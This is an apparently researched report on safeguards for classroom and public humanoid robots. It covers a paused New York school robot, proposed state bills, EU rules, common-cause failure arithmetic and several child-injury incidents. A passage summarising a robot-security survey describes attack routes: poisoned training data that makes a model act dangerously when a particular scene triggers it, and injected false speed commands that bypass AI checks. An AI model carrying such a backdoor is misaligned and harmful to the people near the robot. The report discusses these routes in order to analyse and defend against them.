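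Rosa also pointed out a contradiction in her letter, according to Education Week. The district had told her staff that the robot would not deliver instruction, but a presentation to the board had called it a "tutoring platform". Beehler had also told WKBW that Sally would act as a sort of tutor after hours. A robot that students maintain and troubleshoot in a robotics course needs different safeguards from one that a struggling student confides in, so a board can't judge whether the safeguards are adequate until somebody settles what the robot is for.

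The district said it paused the project because it was working out stronger privacy agreements with the state and wanted to hear from the community, according to a statement in BTPM's *Salamanca schools putting AI project with Realbotix on hold* (2026). The district promised updates, but does not appear to have announced a restart or a cancellation by early December 2026.

### What the district promised

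The promised safeguards cover four layers, and the public could check very few of them.

| Layer | Promise | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | A seated robot whose legs don't work | Descriptions from the district and the company; no reported figures for the force of the arms |
| Limits on speech | Trained on the district's curriculum; returns to schoolwork; avoids sex, violence and gambling; says "I don't know" instead of guessing | Two demonstrations of the avatar; no reported test results |
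| Settings | No facial recognition, no audio or video recording, no internet connection, data stored on campus | Statements from the district and the company; no reported inspection |
| Supervision | Automatic alerts to administrators about suicide, self-harm and other flagged terms | Statements from the company; no reported test of an alert |

The stationary body is the most convincing of these, because anyone who walks into the room can confirm it, though the arms still move.

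The promise about facial recognition added little, since New York already bans the technology in schools. Manno reports that other Realbotix robots have facial recognition, so the board had reason to ask whether Sally would lack the feature or have it turned off.

Beehler's description of a closed system with no internet connection is harder to understand. He also told WKBW that the data would stay on campus "on a cloud server", and the company advertised homework help around the clock. A laptop in a student's bedroom has to reach a campus server over some network. He may have meant only that the robot can't search the public web, which is how Education Week describes it. That limit would keep strange web pages out of its answers but wouldn't protect the server from intruders. A network diagram attached to the contract would have cleared this up.

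Two of the speech limits could also undermine safeguarding. If a student tries to report sexual abuse, a robot that avoids the subject of sex and returns to algebra might end the only attempt the student makes. Beehler said in June that the tool "removes the risk" of inappropriate, inaccurate or biased information, but no speech filter can remove that risk completely.

Students could get homework help from the avatar 24 hours a day, so a desperate student will sometimes turn to it at 11 p.m. on a Saturday, when no administrator is at work to receive the alert. Staff already struggle with false alarms from school monitoring software during the day, and the published accounts of the Salamanca plan don't identify who would respond at night.

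### Codes that recall past conversations

Each student would have an identification code for the robot. In Kiguel's example, a student says, "I'm student number 1234," and the robot offers to continue yesterday's conversation with the avatar. This is useful if they were discussing circuit boards, but it is a serious problem if the student had told the avatar about being bullied, because the bully might be sitting nearby and overhear.

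A classmate could also overhear a code that a student says aloud and use it later to learn what that student has been discussing. After the pause, Realbotix told the press that students would log in through the district's existing systems and that the district would control any encrypted data linked to them. Logging in on a laptop would be safer than saying a number aloud, but the robot could still repeat something private in front of the class. It should remember only schoolwork, or ask the student on screen before it mentions an earlier conversation.

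The codes also complicate the promise that Sally would not record. The robot could keep no sound or video, as promised, while the system still stored text or summaries of every exchange. Replacing names with numbers keeps the names from the company, but the records aren't anonymous, because the district can match each number to a student and a teenager may well mention their own name. Before approving such a feature, a board should know how long the system keeps conversations, which staff can read them, whether parents can ask for them, and what happens to them when a student leaves.

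### Two demonstrations of the avatar

The only public evidence of how Sally talks comes from two conversations. In the first, Kiguel told the avatar that he was being bullied and wanted revenge. It expressed sympathy and told him to go to a trusted adult at school and let a parent know.

The second is Manno's (2026) *I Interviewed Realbotix’s AI Teaching Assistant. Here’s What Happened*. She posed as a student, asked the avatar to do her work, asked whether boys or girls are better at maths, and told it she was failing every class. When she said she was being bullied, the avatar argued against revenge and again recommended a trusted adult. Her internet connection slowed its answers, so at least this version ran over the internet.

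Both replies about bullying were sensible, and they show that the avatar did not simply steer every personal remark back to schoolwork. But bullying is the first thing most adults would think of asking about, and a company preparing for schools would have worked on that answer. Neither article reports whether the talk of revenge set off an alert. A real test would need several further steps:

1. Testers who work for neither the company nor the district use the finished robot and avatar on the district's own network.
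2. They try indirect disclosures, such as "it won't matter after Friday", along with slang, long conversations that begin with homework, and some of the 100 or more languages the company offers.
3. They decide beforehand what counts as a failure, and include any reply that sends a distressed student back to an assignment.
4. They time how long each alert takes to reach someone who can act, at midday and late at night.
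5. They try to read another student's conversations with a borrowed code.

Showing that the avatar's failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 varied trials without a bad reply. That is too many for a teacher to run by hand, but a supplier could automate most of them and let an outside tester choose the wording.

### Reasons to approve and reasons to refuse

Beehler mainly argues that students will use AI whatever the school does, so the school should teach them to use it properly in a system it controls. He also points out that most students have to travel one or two hours to see new technology, and that they could learn to maintain, update and troubleshoot the robot. George Borrello, the area's state senator, expects the programme to bring tutoring to families who can't pay for it. Tina Nephew, who has three students in the district, told WKBW that it might be "something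 really cool" for them (*Salamanca City Central School District puts robotic AI-teaching assistant on hold*, 2026).

These are good reasons to buy something, but perhaps not this robot. The tutoring argument supports the avatar, or any well-supervised AI tutor on a laptop. The robotics argument supports a machine that students can open up and reprogram, which doesn't need silicone skin. Newton and Newton cite research in which tablets taught vocabulary about as well as robots did. The district could probably have had most of the benefits without a lifelike human body, the feature that caused most of the opposition.

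New York State United Teachers (NYSUT), the state's teachers' union, objects to the robot's humanlike body. In an open letter, NYSUT (2026) argues that privacy paperwork can't settle whether a machine that imitates a human being belongs in front of children at all. Its president, Melinda Person, says students need relationships with caring adults. The union's objection would apply even if every safeguard worked. The evidence supporting it is stronger for young children, who imitate robots and believe robots have feelings, than for the 16- to 18-year-olds who would have used Sally a few times a week.

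Both sides appeal to fairness. The Alliance for Quality Education's *AQE Responds to Plans for Humanoid Robot at Salamanca High School* (2026) accuses schools of using underserved students as "guinea pigs" and of consulting parents after the decision. Beehler and Borrello cite the same students' disadvantages as a reason to buy the robot. If the robot had a proven benefit, keeping it from a poor district would be unfair, but without that proof the students bear the risk of testing it. The district planned to measure success mainly through comments from students and teachers, which would show whether they liked Sally but not whether students learned more.

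Parents also complained about the cost. If the district's year groups are about equal in size, around 200 students would have had access in the first year, at nearly $290 each. One parent, Makayla Eschbor, called the plan a waste of money, expected students to lose interest within a month and talked of homeschooling her children. Others wanted the district to hire people instead, although the same sum would probably not cover a teacher's salary and benefits for a full year.

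Another parent, Sierra Abrams, said the plan contradicted "everything we believe" and mentioned the community's environmental problems. The district says the robot uses about as much electricity as a laptop, which answers only part of that concern. Manno, WKBW and Education Week do not identify any of the residents they quote as Seneca, or report a position from the Seneca Nation's government. That is a large gap for a school on Seneca land where almost a third of the students are Native American, and the district could have asked the Nation before the vote.

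The objection that got the most attention concerns the supplier. Realbotix's parent company bought the business behind RealDoll, a maker of sex dolls, in 2024. The company says the two businesses share no staff, premises or technology, and that Sally was a new, purpose-built machine. Gould (2026), in *Aborted plan for life-like robot in NY classroom alarms state teachers union*, reports that students had helped design it as a young woman with long brown hair. A school may reasonably refuse the robot because of the RealDoll connection, since it has to trust the supplier with students' records, and teenagers will look the company up and make jokes that a teacher has to deal with. The connection doesn't show how strong the robot's arms are or how well its filters work.

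### Who could have stopped it

NYSUT says no state law or policy stopped the robot. The union credits a news story, its readers and the commissioner's letter, and says the law would not have required "a single question" first. This is slightly overstated, because a New York student privacy law, in place since 2014, requires privacy terms in contracts with suppliers who receive student data. But the union is right that nobody outside the district had to approve a humanoid as such. The district could buy one with a single board vote, and Manno's article appeared only after that vote.

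It would have been better for the board to hear from parents, teachers and the Seneca Nation in the spring, see independent test results, and make the purchase conditional on both. Pausing after the vote was more awkward because the district had already agreed to spend the money, Beehler had defended the plan in public, and refusing would have meant admitting a mistake. The district could still refuse in July, since Kiguel said Realbotix would respect any decision it made.

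### Two bills in the New York Assembly

Two Assembly members responded with bills. A11662, *An Act to amend the education law, in relation to human-led instruction* (New York State Assembly, 2026), would keep humanoids out of most lessons. A11693, *An Act to amend the education law, in relation to humanoid robots* (New York State Assembly, 2026), would make each district write its own policy, which would have to forbid humanoids from teaching.

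| | A11662 | A11693 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 31 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Who must comply | Public, charter and private schools | Public and charter schools |
| Main rule | No buying, leasing or using a humanoid in an instructional setting | A written policy that bars AI-enabled humanoids from teaching, tutoring and grading |
| Exceptions | Temporary use in robotics and similar courses, demonstrations, research and repairs | None listed, but uses other than teaching remain legal |
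| Chatbots and avatars | Only as a supplement, under a certified educator's direct supervision | In the title but not in the rules |
| Student data | No biometric or emotion data; no conversations kept after a session | No rules |
| Takes effect | 180 days after becoming law | 90 days after becoming law |

Both bills went to the Assembly's education committee, and neither appears to have moved since. If either bill hasn't passed when New York's two-year legislative session ends at the close of 2026, a sponsor would have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

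Under A11662, Salamanca's robotics class could study Sally but could not ask it about the course, because the robot may not teach even in a permitted setting. Beehler's example, in which a student asks Sally to explain an Arduino (a small programmable circuit board), would be illegal. The avatar would probably have to stop tutoring students at home too, since no certified educator supervises them there. A11693 would stop the robot from tutoring but still allow the avatar to do so, although students would probably have had far more conversations with the avatar.

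The bills also define a humanoid differently. A11662 covers robots designed to resemble a human body, while A11693 covers any AI-enabled robot designed or marketed to simulate human appearance, movement, voice or social interaction. Under A11693, a tabletop robot shaped like an owl could count if it chats like a person. This wider definition could cover the small robots used to help autistic pupils practise conversation, which have better evidence of benefit than lifelike humanoids.

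### Deleting conversations and investigating harm

A11662 would bar schools from keeping students' prompts, conversations and recordings once a session ends. This would prevent Sally from remembering yesterday's chat and leave very little for a hacker to steal. It would also destroy the evidence when something goes wrong. Suppose that on Friday the avatar gives a student dangerous weight-loss advice, and on Saturday she tells her mother. The school could not find out what the avatar wrote, why the filter missed it or whether other students got the same advice. The bill has no exception for safeguarding, so the school might have to delete a message about self-harm before a counsellor could read it.

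Keeping only flagged conversations would lose the ones investigators most need, which are those the software failed to flag. A school could instead keep every conversation for a short time, perhaps 14 days, in encrypted storage. Two named people would have to open it together, and could do so only after a complaint or an alert. The school would keep conversations under investigation until the case closed. For a robot that gives 1,000 replies each school day, the store would hold about 10,000 replies at any time, compared with about 180,000 if the school kept a full year.

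A second log could omit the student's words and record the time, the software version, any rule that blocked a reply and the name of whoever received an alert. It would show whether the alert system worked but not whether the avatar's advice was good. The EU's AI Act takes a very different approach from A11662. Organisations that use high-risk systems, including those that evaluate what students have learned, must keep automatic logs for at least six months, though the logs need not contain whole conversations.

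### A demonstration in Monza and the EU's rules

Italian pupils much younger than Salamanca's met two humanoids on 26 November 2026, according to Zazoom's *Robot umanoidi HONOR in una scuola primaria di Monza* (2026). Pederzoli's *Monza* (2026) reports that the robots, A1 Vita Boy and D1 Flash, come from the Chinese electronics company Honor and that the children asked them questions. Vita Boy moves among the desks and points out mistakes without scolding. The event was a demonstration, according to Zazoom's *Arriva a scuola il robot assistente che gira tra i banchi* (2026), so it does not show how such a robot would perform over a term. La Tecnica della Scuola adds that the robot assistant will not read the children's emotions.

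The last point is more a legal requirement than a concession. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or tone of voice. It generally doesn't cover software that infers from a pupil's words alone that the pupil is upset.

The ban limits speech monitors like the Grounded Observer, which adjust a robot's replies when someone seems frustrated. In an EU school, such a monitor could use the transcript, but the supplier would need a medical or safety reason to use the child's voice or expression. It would be hard to tell from the transcript that a child who insists everything is fine is crying. The ban also still allows the robot to display emotions, which may affect a six-year-old more than having their own emotions read.

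Machinery law covers the physical risks of a humanoid robot in a classroom. A two-legged robot could fall on seated pupils, who can't step back quickly. The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to reduce the danger of contact and the psychological stress of sharing a space with a machine, and it requires an independent body to assess certain safety functions that rely on machine learning. Robots already on the market by that date can stay on the market under the old rules, so a school that buys one in the winter of 2026–27 should check which law is listed in the manufacturer's declaration of conformity.

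The Toy Safety Regulation has a longer delay: it came into force on 1 January 2026 but mostly applies from 1 August 2030. It covers products intended for play by children under 14, and makers will have to consider mental health as well as physical injury. It would cover a companion robot sold for play but probably not a classroom assistant sold as teaching equipment, even if the same children treated both the same way.

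These laws mainly regulate what companies may sell. The ban on emotion recognition also applies to schools that use such systems, but none of the three laws requires a school to consider whether it needs a robot.

### A code of practice from 2019

Newton and Newton proposed that a school write a policy before it brings in a robot teacher and reconsider it whenever a more capable robot arrives. The policy would include a code of practice with ten rules, which they based on their review of earlier research and on comments from colleagues and practising teachers.

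The first rule requires a collective judgement on the values in the robot's teaching and on which matters to reserve for human teachers. Others require a human teacher to be present, change the robot's inappropriate decisions, and limit younger children's time with it. The school should keep data securely, for as short a time as possible, and then destroy it. The remaining rules concern children's development. For example, children should practise dealing with people and not leave their thinking to the robot.

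Much of this has aged well, even though the code predates robots that run on large language models. With a collective judgement, the Salamanca district might have heard in May the objections it met in July. The rule on data is also more workable than deletion after every session, because a school can argue that it needs two weeks to investigate a complaint. The two researchers also report that children in an earlier study were willing to befriend robot assistants, but few wanted robots to grade their work or monitor their behaviour. The makers of a robot that points out mistakes might want to ask pupils how they feel about being corrected by it.

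The code is vaguer where a school would most want help. It sets no figure for the time limit and doesn't specify who takes part in the collective judgement. It requires a teacher in the room partly because that person "has the off-switch", but a walking humanoid may fall when someone switches it off. It has no rules on contact force, disclosures of abuse, or incident reporting. It applies only to robots that teach, so it doesn't cover a delivery robot in the corridor or a tutor on a laptop at home. No one seems to have tested whether schools that follow the code have fewer problems.

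Newton and Newton wrote the code for schools that had already decided to use a robot. A school that adopts the code should also require the approvers to write down, before signing a contract, what evidence would lead them to reject the robot and who has the authority to reject it.

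## Whether the layers fail together

One fault or condition can disable several of a robot's safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, two checks that depend on the same camera may protect a child little better than one. People who approve a robot usually see a list of its safeguards, and a long list looks reassuring even when the safeguards could fail together.

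### Swiss cheese and multiplication

In the best-known image of layered protection, the British psychologist James Reason compared each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move as conditions change. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up.

Reason distinguished the mistakes of people on the spot, such as a carer who presses the wrong button, from latent conditions. These are earlier decisions by designers, buyers and managers that may cause no trouble for years. A latent condition can open holes in several slices at once. If a school cuts a teaching assistant's hours, there may be nobody to supervise the corridor, clean the robot's sensors or read alerts. The image helps explain an accident afterwards, but it contains no numbers, so a school can't use it to decide whether another safeguard is worth the money.

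Chemical companies wanted numbers, and in the 1990s they developed a method called layer of protection analysis. An analyst works through one possible accident at a time:

1. Choose a single chain of events, such as the corridor robot heading for a child and hitting them.
2. Estimate how often the chain starts.
3. Estimate how often each safeguard would fail when needed.
4. Multiply these figures and compare the result with the rate of harm the company will accept.

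For independent layers with failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is:

**harm rate = rate of dangerous events × p₁ × p₂ × …**

Suppose the corridor robot heads for a child 100 times a year, and two layers each fail 10% of the time, independently of each other. The school can then expect 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 harm a year. These figures are assumptions, because nobody seems to have measured them for a robot in a school.

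### What counts as an independent layer

Analysts in the process industries count a safeguard as an independent layer only if it meets three conditions. It must be able to prevent the harm by itself in the time available. It must not depend on whatever started the event, or on any part of another layer already counted. Someone must be able to test it and record the results.

Most lists of safety layers get shorter when these conditions are applied. The table considers a case where the corridor robot's camera software has failed to detect a child standing by the coat pegs, and the robot keeps moving.

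| Safeguard | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software filter that slows the robot near people | No | It uses the camera software that has just failed |
| Plan checker that rejects routes through people | No | It uses a map made by the same software |
| Bumper wired directly to the brakes | Yes, at low speed | It needs no camera, but it works only after contact |
| Speed limit of 0.1 m/s beside the pegs | Yes, if it works without the camera | It keeps the force of contact low |
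| Adult in the corridor with a stop button | Perhaps | The adult has to be watching and close enough |
| Remote operator | Perhaps | A person may spot the child, but only if the camera and the network work |
| Sign saying "Keep clear" | No | A young child may not be able to read it |

A supplier could truthfully list seven safeguards here, but the school can rely on only two without a person's help. Even those two could fail together if one motor controller runs both the speed limit and the brakes. Which safeguards matter also depends on the accident. If a robot with a flat battery rolls down a ramp, the brakes matter far more than the camera.

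### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Reliability engineers often divide a layer's failures into those it shares with another layer and those it has alone. Suppose 20% of each layer's failures in the corridor example share a cause:

1. The shared cause disables both layers in 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of dangerous events.
2. Each layer fails for its own reasons in 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of events. Both do so by coincidence in 0.08² = 0.0064 of them.
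3. The joint probability is 0.02 + 0.0064 = 0.0264, so 100 dangerous events lead to about 2.6 harms a year instead of 1.

The shared cause accounts for a fifth of each layer's failures but three quarters of the harm. The next table shows how the cause's share of the harm changes with its share of the failures, and how much a third layer helps if the same cause also disables that layer.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Harms a year with two layers | Harms a year with three layers |
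|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

A third layer prevents 90% of the remaining harm if the layers are independent, but only about 22% if 20% of failures share a cause. The school would do better to keep two layers and remove the shared cause, which would prevent 62%. A supplier's extra software check on the same camera therefore adds less protection than it seems to.

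Layers can also fail together without sharing any part, because some situations make every layer more likely to fail. Suppose a school robot has 100 dangerous events a year, 90 during lessons and ten while classes change rooms. Each of its two layers fails in 5% of the events during lessons and 55% of those during room changes. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, but the events during lessons lead to about 0.2 harms a year, and those during room changes lead to about 3. If the school parks the robot while classes change rooms, it prevents 93% of the harm without buying anything.

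### Shared causes in a school or care home

The camera is the most obvious shared cause of failure, because it may feed the person detector, the map, the plan checker and the remote operator's screen. Low winter sun through a corridor window could blind the camera and make all four fail at once. A second camera of the same type beside the first would be blinded too, so a different kind of sensor, such as a bumper or a laser scanner, gives more protection.

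Safety layers that share a network can fail together. If the remote operator, the alerts and a wireless stop button all use the school's Wi-Fi, a failed router cuts off all three. A single software update can also remove the speed limit, erase the no-go zones and change how staff stop the robot.

One adult may also account for several of the layers listed in a safety plan. A teaching assistant might carry the stop button, receive the alerts on her phone and close the gate to the infants' wing. If she is busy treating a pupil's nosebleed, the school loses all three safeguards at once.

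For a talking robot, the weak point is speech recognition, because the safety layers all rely on the same transcript. Suppose a filter, a conversation monitor and an alert system each miss one disclosure of abuse in 20 when the transcript is correct. If their failures were independent, all three would miss only one in 8,000. But if the software loses the crucial word in one disclosure out of ten, all three receive the same harmless-looking sentence, and the robot misses about one in ten.

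Several layers can also be weaker at once because of who is near the robot. Person detectors, force limits and separation distances can all protect a child less well than an adult, so a manufacturer could test each layer properly on adults and still sell a robot whose layers all weaken around a four-year-old. A care home faces a similar problem with a frail resident who has dementia.

A site can find many shared causes of failure in an afternoon, using a child-sized dummy with no pupils present. Staff cover the camera, switch off the router or send the named adult out of the room, one at a time, and note which safeguards stop working. If one change disables two or more safeguards, they share a cause of failure. Updates are harder to test this way, which is another reason to repeat the commissioning checks after each one.

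### Faults that spread inside the robot

Feng and colleagues examine how faults travel inside a robot in their survey, published in September 2026. The four layers in the survey are parts of the machine, not safeguards. They are the sensors and motors, the operating system and internal messages, the AI models that perceive and plan, and the cloud services and data. The survey concludes that problems rarely stay in the layer where they start, and it traces three routes:

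- An attacker shines a laser at a sensor, the software detects an object that isn't there, and the robot brakes hard for nothing.
- An attacker's program joins the robot's internal message network and sends a false speed command. The command bypasses the AI models, along with any checks built into them.
- Somebody corrupts the training data, and the model behaves normally until a particular scene triggers a dangerous action.

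Accidents can cause failures similar to those caused by attacks. Glare or a badly calibrated camera can produce the same false picture as a laser, and an incompatible update can have the same effect as a malicious one. Timing faults are especially difficult for layered safety. The survey cites research in which small delays made a robot deviate from its path without triggering its fail-safes. If a message giving a child's position reaches the corridor robot's filter one second late, the message may look normal even though the child has moved.

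Little of this evidence comes from robots at work in places like schools. Feng and colleagues describe the three routes as illustrations, not a full classification, and rebuild their worked examples from published experiments, many of which are deliberate attacks on self-driving cars, drones and factory robots. Some of the research does concern equipment in use. For example, one team scanned the internet and found exposed robot control systems through which outsiders could reach sensors and even move robots, though this doesn't show that anyone was injured. The survey's table lists 13 safety benchmarks and labels only two as real-world initiatives: the guidelines for a 2026 competition and a security company's white paper.

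Feng and colleagues also caution against relying on simulations, which often model sensors as perfectly calibrated and reset after each trial. A simulated robot that knocks over a lamp may count as having recovered because the lamp is back in place for the next run. The survey argues convincingly that faults can spread between layers, but it doesn't give a school a measured figure to replace the assumed 20%. The gap extends beyond this survey, since *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* also calls for more research that spans physical safety, cybersecurity and ethics.

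### A toddler and a security robot

Injuries might show whether layers fail together outside the laboratory. On 7 July 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot was patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, when a 16-month-old boy was hurt. The robot weighed 300 pounds (136 kg), according to *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016).

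The company and the family gave different accounts. Knightscope (2016) reported that the boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. According to the company, he then ran backwards into the front of the robot, it stopped, and he fell. KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident* reports that his mother, Tiffany Teng, said the robot hit his head and ran over his right foot while she tried to push it back.

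The robot's safety layers included a typical speed of about 1 mph (close to the corridor robot's), nearly 30 sensors, software to steer around people, and motors that should register an obstacle. If the company is right, the robot steered and stopped as designed, and the boy was hurt because a toddler can run into a robot that is steering away from him or stopping. If his mother is right, steering, stopping and contact detection all failed within a few seconds, which would suggest a common cause.

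Knightscope's evidence doesn't settle the question. The company pointed out that the sensors recorded no vibration and the motors no fault, but a robot that couldn't detect a toddler's foot under its wheels could have produced the same records. The company was using the robot's own sensors to check whether those sensors had failed. It also said the robot's video did not show it knocking the boy down, though Teng thought the camera angles might have missed part of what happened.

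Knightscope apologised for what it called a "freakish accident", and the shopping centre took its two robots out of service. But by the company's account, the K5 had resumed its patrol as soon as the boy's family picked him up and the path was clear. The report does not mention anyone inspecting the robot first. A school should require a member of staff to restart a robot after any contact with a child.

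### A chess robot in Moscow

In July 2022 a robot arm broke the finger of a seven-year-old boy at the Moscow Chess Open. In the video described by The Washington Times (2022), the arm removed a piece from the board and the boy quickly moved one of his own onto the same square. The arm then came down to take the new piece and gripped his finger instead. Adults took about 15 seconds to free him.

The known safeguards at the Moscow chess event were a rule that players should give the arm time to finish, and adults close by. The rule depended on a seven-year-old holding back in the middle of a competitive game. This is why instructions come last in the order of risk reduction. AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022) reports that four adults rushed in, but they could only shorten the injury.

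Nobody seems to have published the arm's force limit or said whether it had a sensor that could tell a finger from a chess piece. The 15 seconds also need explaining. Perhaps no emergency stop was within reach, nobody pressed it, or pressing it stopped the arm but left the gripper closed. Buyers of robots with grippers should check that staff can open the gripper by hand after a stop.

Officials gave inconsistent replies. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said the federation had rented the robot, its operators had apparently overlooked some flaws, and the boy had hurried (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022, *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*). Sergey Smagin, a vice-president of the national federation, called the robot "absolutely safe" and the injury a coincidence (Silicon UK, *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy’s Finger*). The boy finished the tournament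 with his finger in a cast, and his parents were reportedly contacting prosecutors (International Business Times).

Lazarev also said that the robot had appeared at many earlier events without an incident. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even 100 games without an injury would be compatible with a true injury rate of about 3 in 100.

### Humanoid shows in China

Several people have been hurt at humanoid robot shows in China since late 2025. The most fully reported case happened on 12 November 2025, when a kindergarten took its pupils to a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei. The children stood in a circle around a humanoid made by Unitree. An operator was controlling the robot when it took two steps forward and spun with one leg raised, and its foot hit a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four baby teeth, according to a Chinese news report, 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落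 赔偿金额中未来美容修复成争议焦点* (2026).

The museum said the operator, who worked for the company that supplied the show, had misjudged the safe distance during a training and rehearsal period. The girl's mother said there was no barrier, warning line or dedicated attendant. She had repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's logs and any investigation report, but had received none of them.

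The operator started the kick and was also responsible for making sure nobody was within range. In layer of protection analysis, a person whose mistake starts an accident can't also count as a layer against it. If the mother's account is right, the children may have had no independent layer except warnings in the robot's documents and teachers who didn't control the machine.

The supplier responded mostly by negotiating over money. The family asked for 150,000 yuan. The company offered 20,000 yuan on top of medical costs and called it humanitarian aid, not compensation it was liable for, according to 第一财经's *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (2026). By 29 August 2026 the two sides had settled on undisclosed terms, according to 三立新聞網's *5歲女童遭機器人「爆頭迴旋踢」！噴血慘斷4顆牙 官方證實：宇樹機器人* (2026).

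A show in Shaanxi province on 21 March 2026 had more protection. The robot, believed to be a Unitree G1, danced inside a cordon with handlers nearby, according to NDTV. Its outstretched arm still hit a boy in the face. The cordon must have been too close, or the boy had leaned or stepped across it. The handlers pulled the robot away at once, but it carried on with its routine, which suggests no sensor stopped it on contact. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) attributes the injury to the robot's failure to detect the boy. But a robot replaying a fixed dance may not have been running any software to detect people, and the operator doesn't appear to have explained the accident publicly.

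The next month, a humanoid performing at a sports event at Xi'an Eurasia University turned towards a student and pulled her into a hug. Staff separated them, and she was unhurt. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the university called it a malfunction and that the robot's supplier suggested drones at the event had interfered with its signals. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. If it is correct, a wireless stop button on the same frequency might have failed too, which would make the radio link a shared cause of failure. Ticong quotes a robotics researcher, Gao Huan, who thought it more important to ask why the robot could still touch anyone once it had started to behave abnormally. Making the robot stop whenever it lost a clear signal would partly address this concern.

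Two other cases are less well documented. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a humanoid collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu early in the year. On 1 June, another humanoid kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial arts show in Xinjiang. According to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 中国新闻周刊, many children were watching up close with no solid barrier. NDTV reports that the boy's mother complained that staff had reacted slowly.

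Huang Nan, who manages operations at an amusement park, told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can go into this business. Huang's park has four trained operators and puts a second person in charge of safety at every show. It forbids large, fast movements while the robot is interacting with children, and clears the area before any big move. But Huang said the industry has no common standard, so such precautions depend on each operator's self-discipline. The second person is the most useful of these precautions because they can notice the operator's mistakes. They count as a separate layer if they have their own way to stop the robot.

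None of these cases clearly shows one cause disabling several working layers. The mother's account of the Stanford accident and the supplier's account of the Xi'an one would fit that pattern, but neither has been confirmed. In Xiangyang and Xinjiang, the more basic problem was having few layers at all. A school comparing sophisticated monitoring systems should first make sure it has a barrier, a second adult and a working stop button.

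### Why incident reports cannot give an accident rate

An accident rate needs a complete count of accidents and a measure of how much people used the robots. News reports provide neither.

The count is incomplete because journalists hear about injuries by chance. The Xiangyang case reached the press nine months later, when the family and the companies still couldn't agree on compensation. If they had settled quickly, the public might never have heard of it. An accident on video is more likely to make the news than one in a care home bedroom. Reports also leave out cases where a barrier or an attentive adult prevented an injury, so the layers seem to fail almost every time.

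Databases built from news reports have the same gaps and can add errors. AI Incident Database's *Incident 51*, the entry on the Stanford accident, lists 27 reports of a single event. One of them is mainly about a different robot, which an animal charity stopped using the following year. The entry also dates the accident to 7 July in one place and 12 July in another. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) is listed under August 2026, although the girl in Xiangyang was hurt in November 2025. Its AI-generated text refers to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", but the museum said that a person was operating it. Counting such entries by year or by cause would misclassify this accident.

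Information about how much these robots are used is even scarcer. 中国新闻周刊 cites estimates that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would pass 10 billion in 2026. If the number of shows also grew tenfold, a fivefold rise in injuries would mean the injury rate per show had halved. Nobody appears to have published the number of shows.

Knightscope is the exception, because it reported that its K5 robots had operated for more than 35,000 hours with no earlier reported incidents. One injury is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from one injury in about 6,300 hours to one in 1.4 million. The count is also uncertain, because a security guard reportedly told Teng that a robot had hit another child the same week. If that is true, the best estimate of the rate doubles.

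Hours are a poor measure because an hour in an empty car park at night counts as much as an hour among families on a Saturday afternoon. For a school, the useful figure would be injuries per 1,000 encounters between the robot and a child. The animal charity's car park would add very few encounters to that count.

### Records and trials that could measure the risk

Schools and care homes could produce better figures by all keeping the same simple record and sending it to a body that doesn't sell robots. For each robot, staff would note its hours of use and roughly how many people it passed. They would also describe every dangerous event, including those that hurt no one, with the time, place and software version. Most importantly, they would list the layers in place and note which worked.

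The form also needs a severity scale. Feng and colleagues adapt one with five grades, from a data fault with no physical effect to severe injury or death. They record separately whether the safety mechanisms failed, which is useful because a serious failure can end harmlessly by luck. But the fourth grade is so broad that it could include both the unhurt student in Xi'an and a child with a bruised face, so a school would need to describe the injury as well.

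Such records would show whether layers fail together. In the earlier example, each layer fails in 10% of dangerous events. If the layers fail independently, the second also fails in 10% of the events in which the first fails. If 20% of their failures share a cause, that figure rises to 26%. About 400 dangerous events would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases, because the first layer would fail in around 40 of them. The second layer would also fail in about four of those 40 events if the failures were independent, and in ten or eleven if 20% shared a cause. At 100 dangerous events per school each year, 20 schools could record 400 in less than a term.

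The robot's own log isn't enough to show whether the layers fail together. If the camera software fails to detect a child, the filter doesn't slow the robot and the log doesn't record a dangerous event, so the worst shared failures would be missing from the data. For a few sample weeks, somebody should watch the corridor or review video from a separate camera, with parents' agreement and a short deadline for deleting the recordings. The site should also keep its own copy of the robot's log. The family in Xiangyang had to ask the companies involved for a copy and still didn't have it nine months later.

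Before pupils meet the robot, engineers could test it with deliberate faults. They could cover the camera and send the robot towards a child-sized dummy 40 times to see how often the bumper and the speed limit keep the contact gentle, then repeat the runs with the network off. This would show how well the remaining layers work after a known fault, but not how often the fault happens in a normal week.

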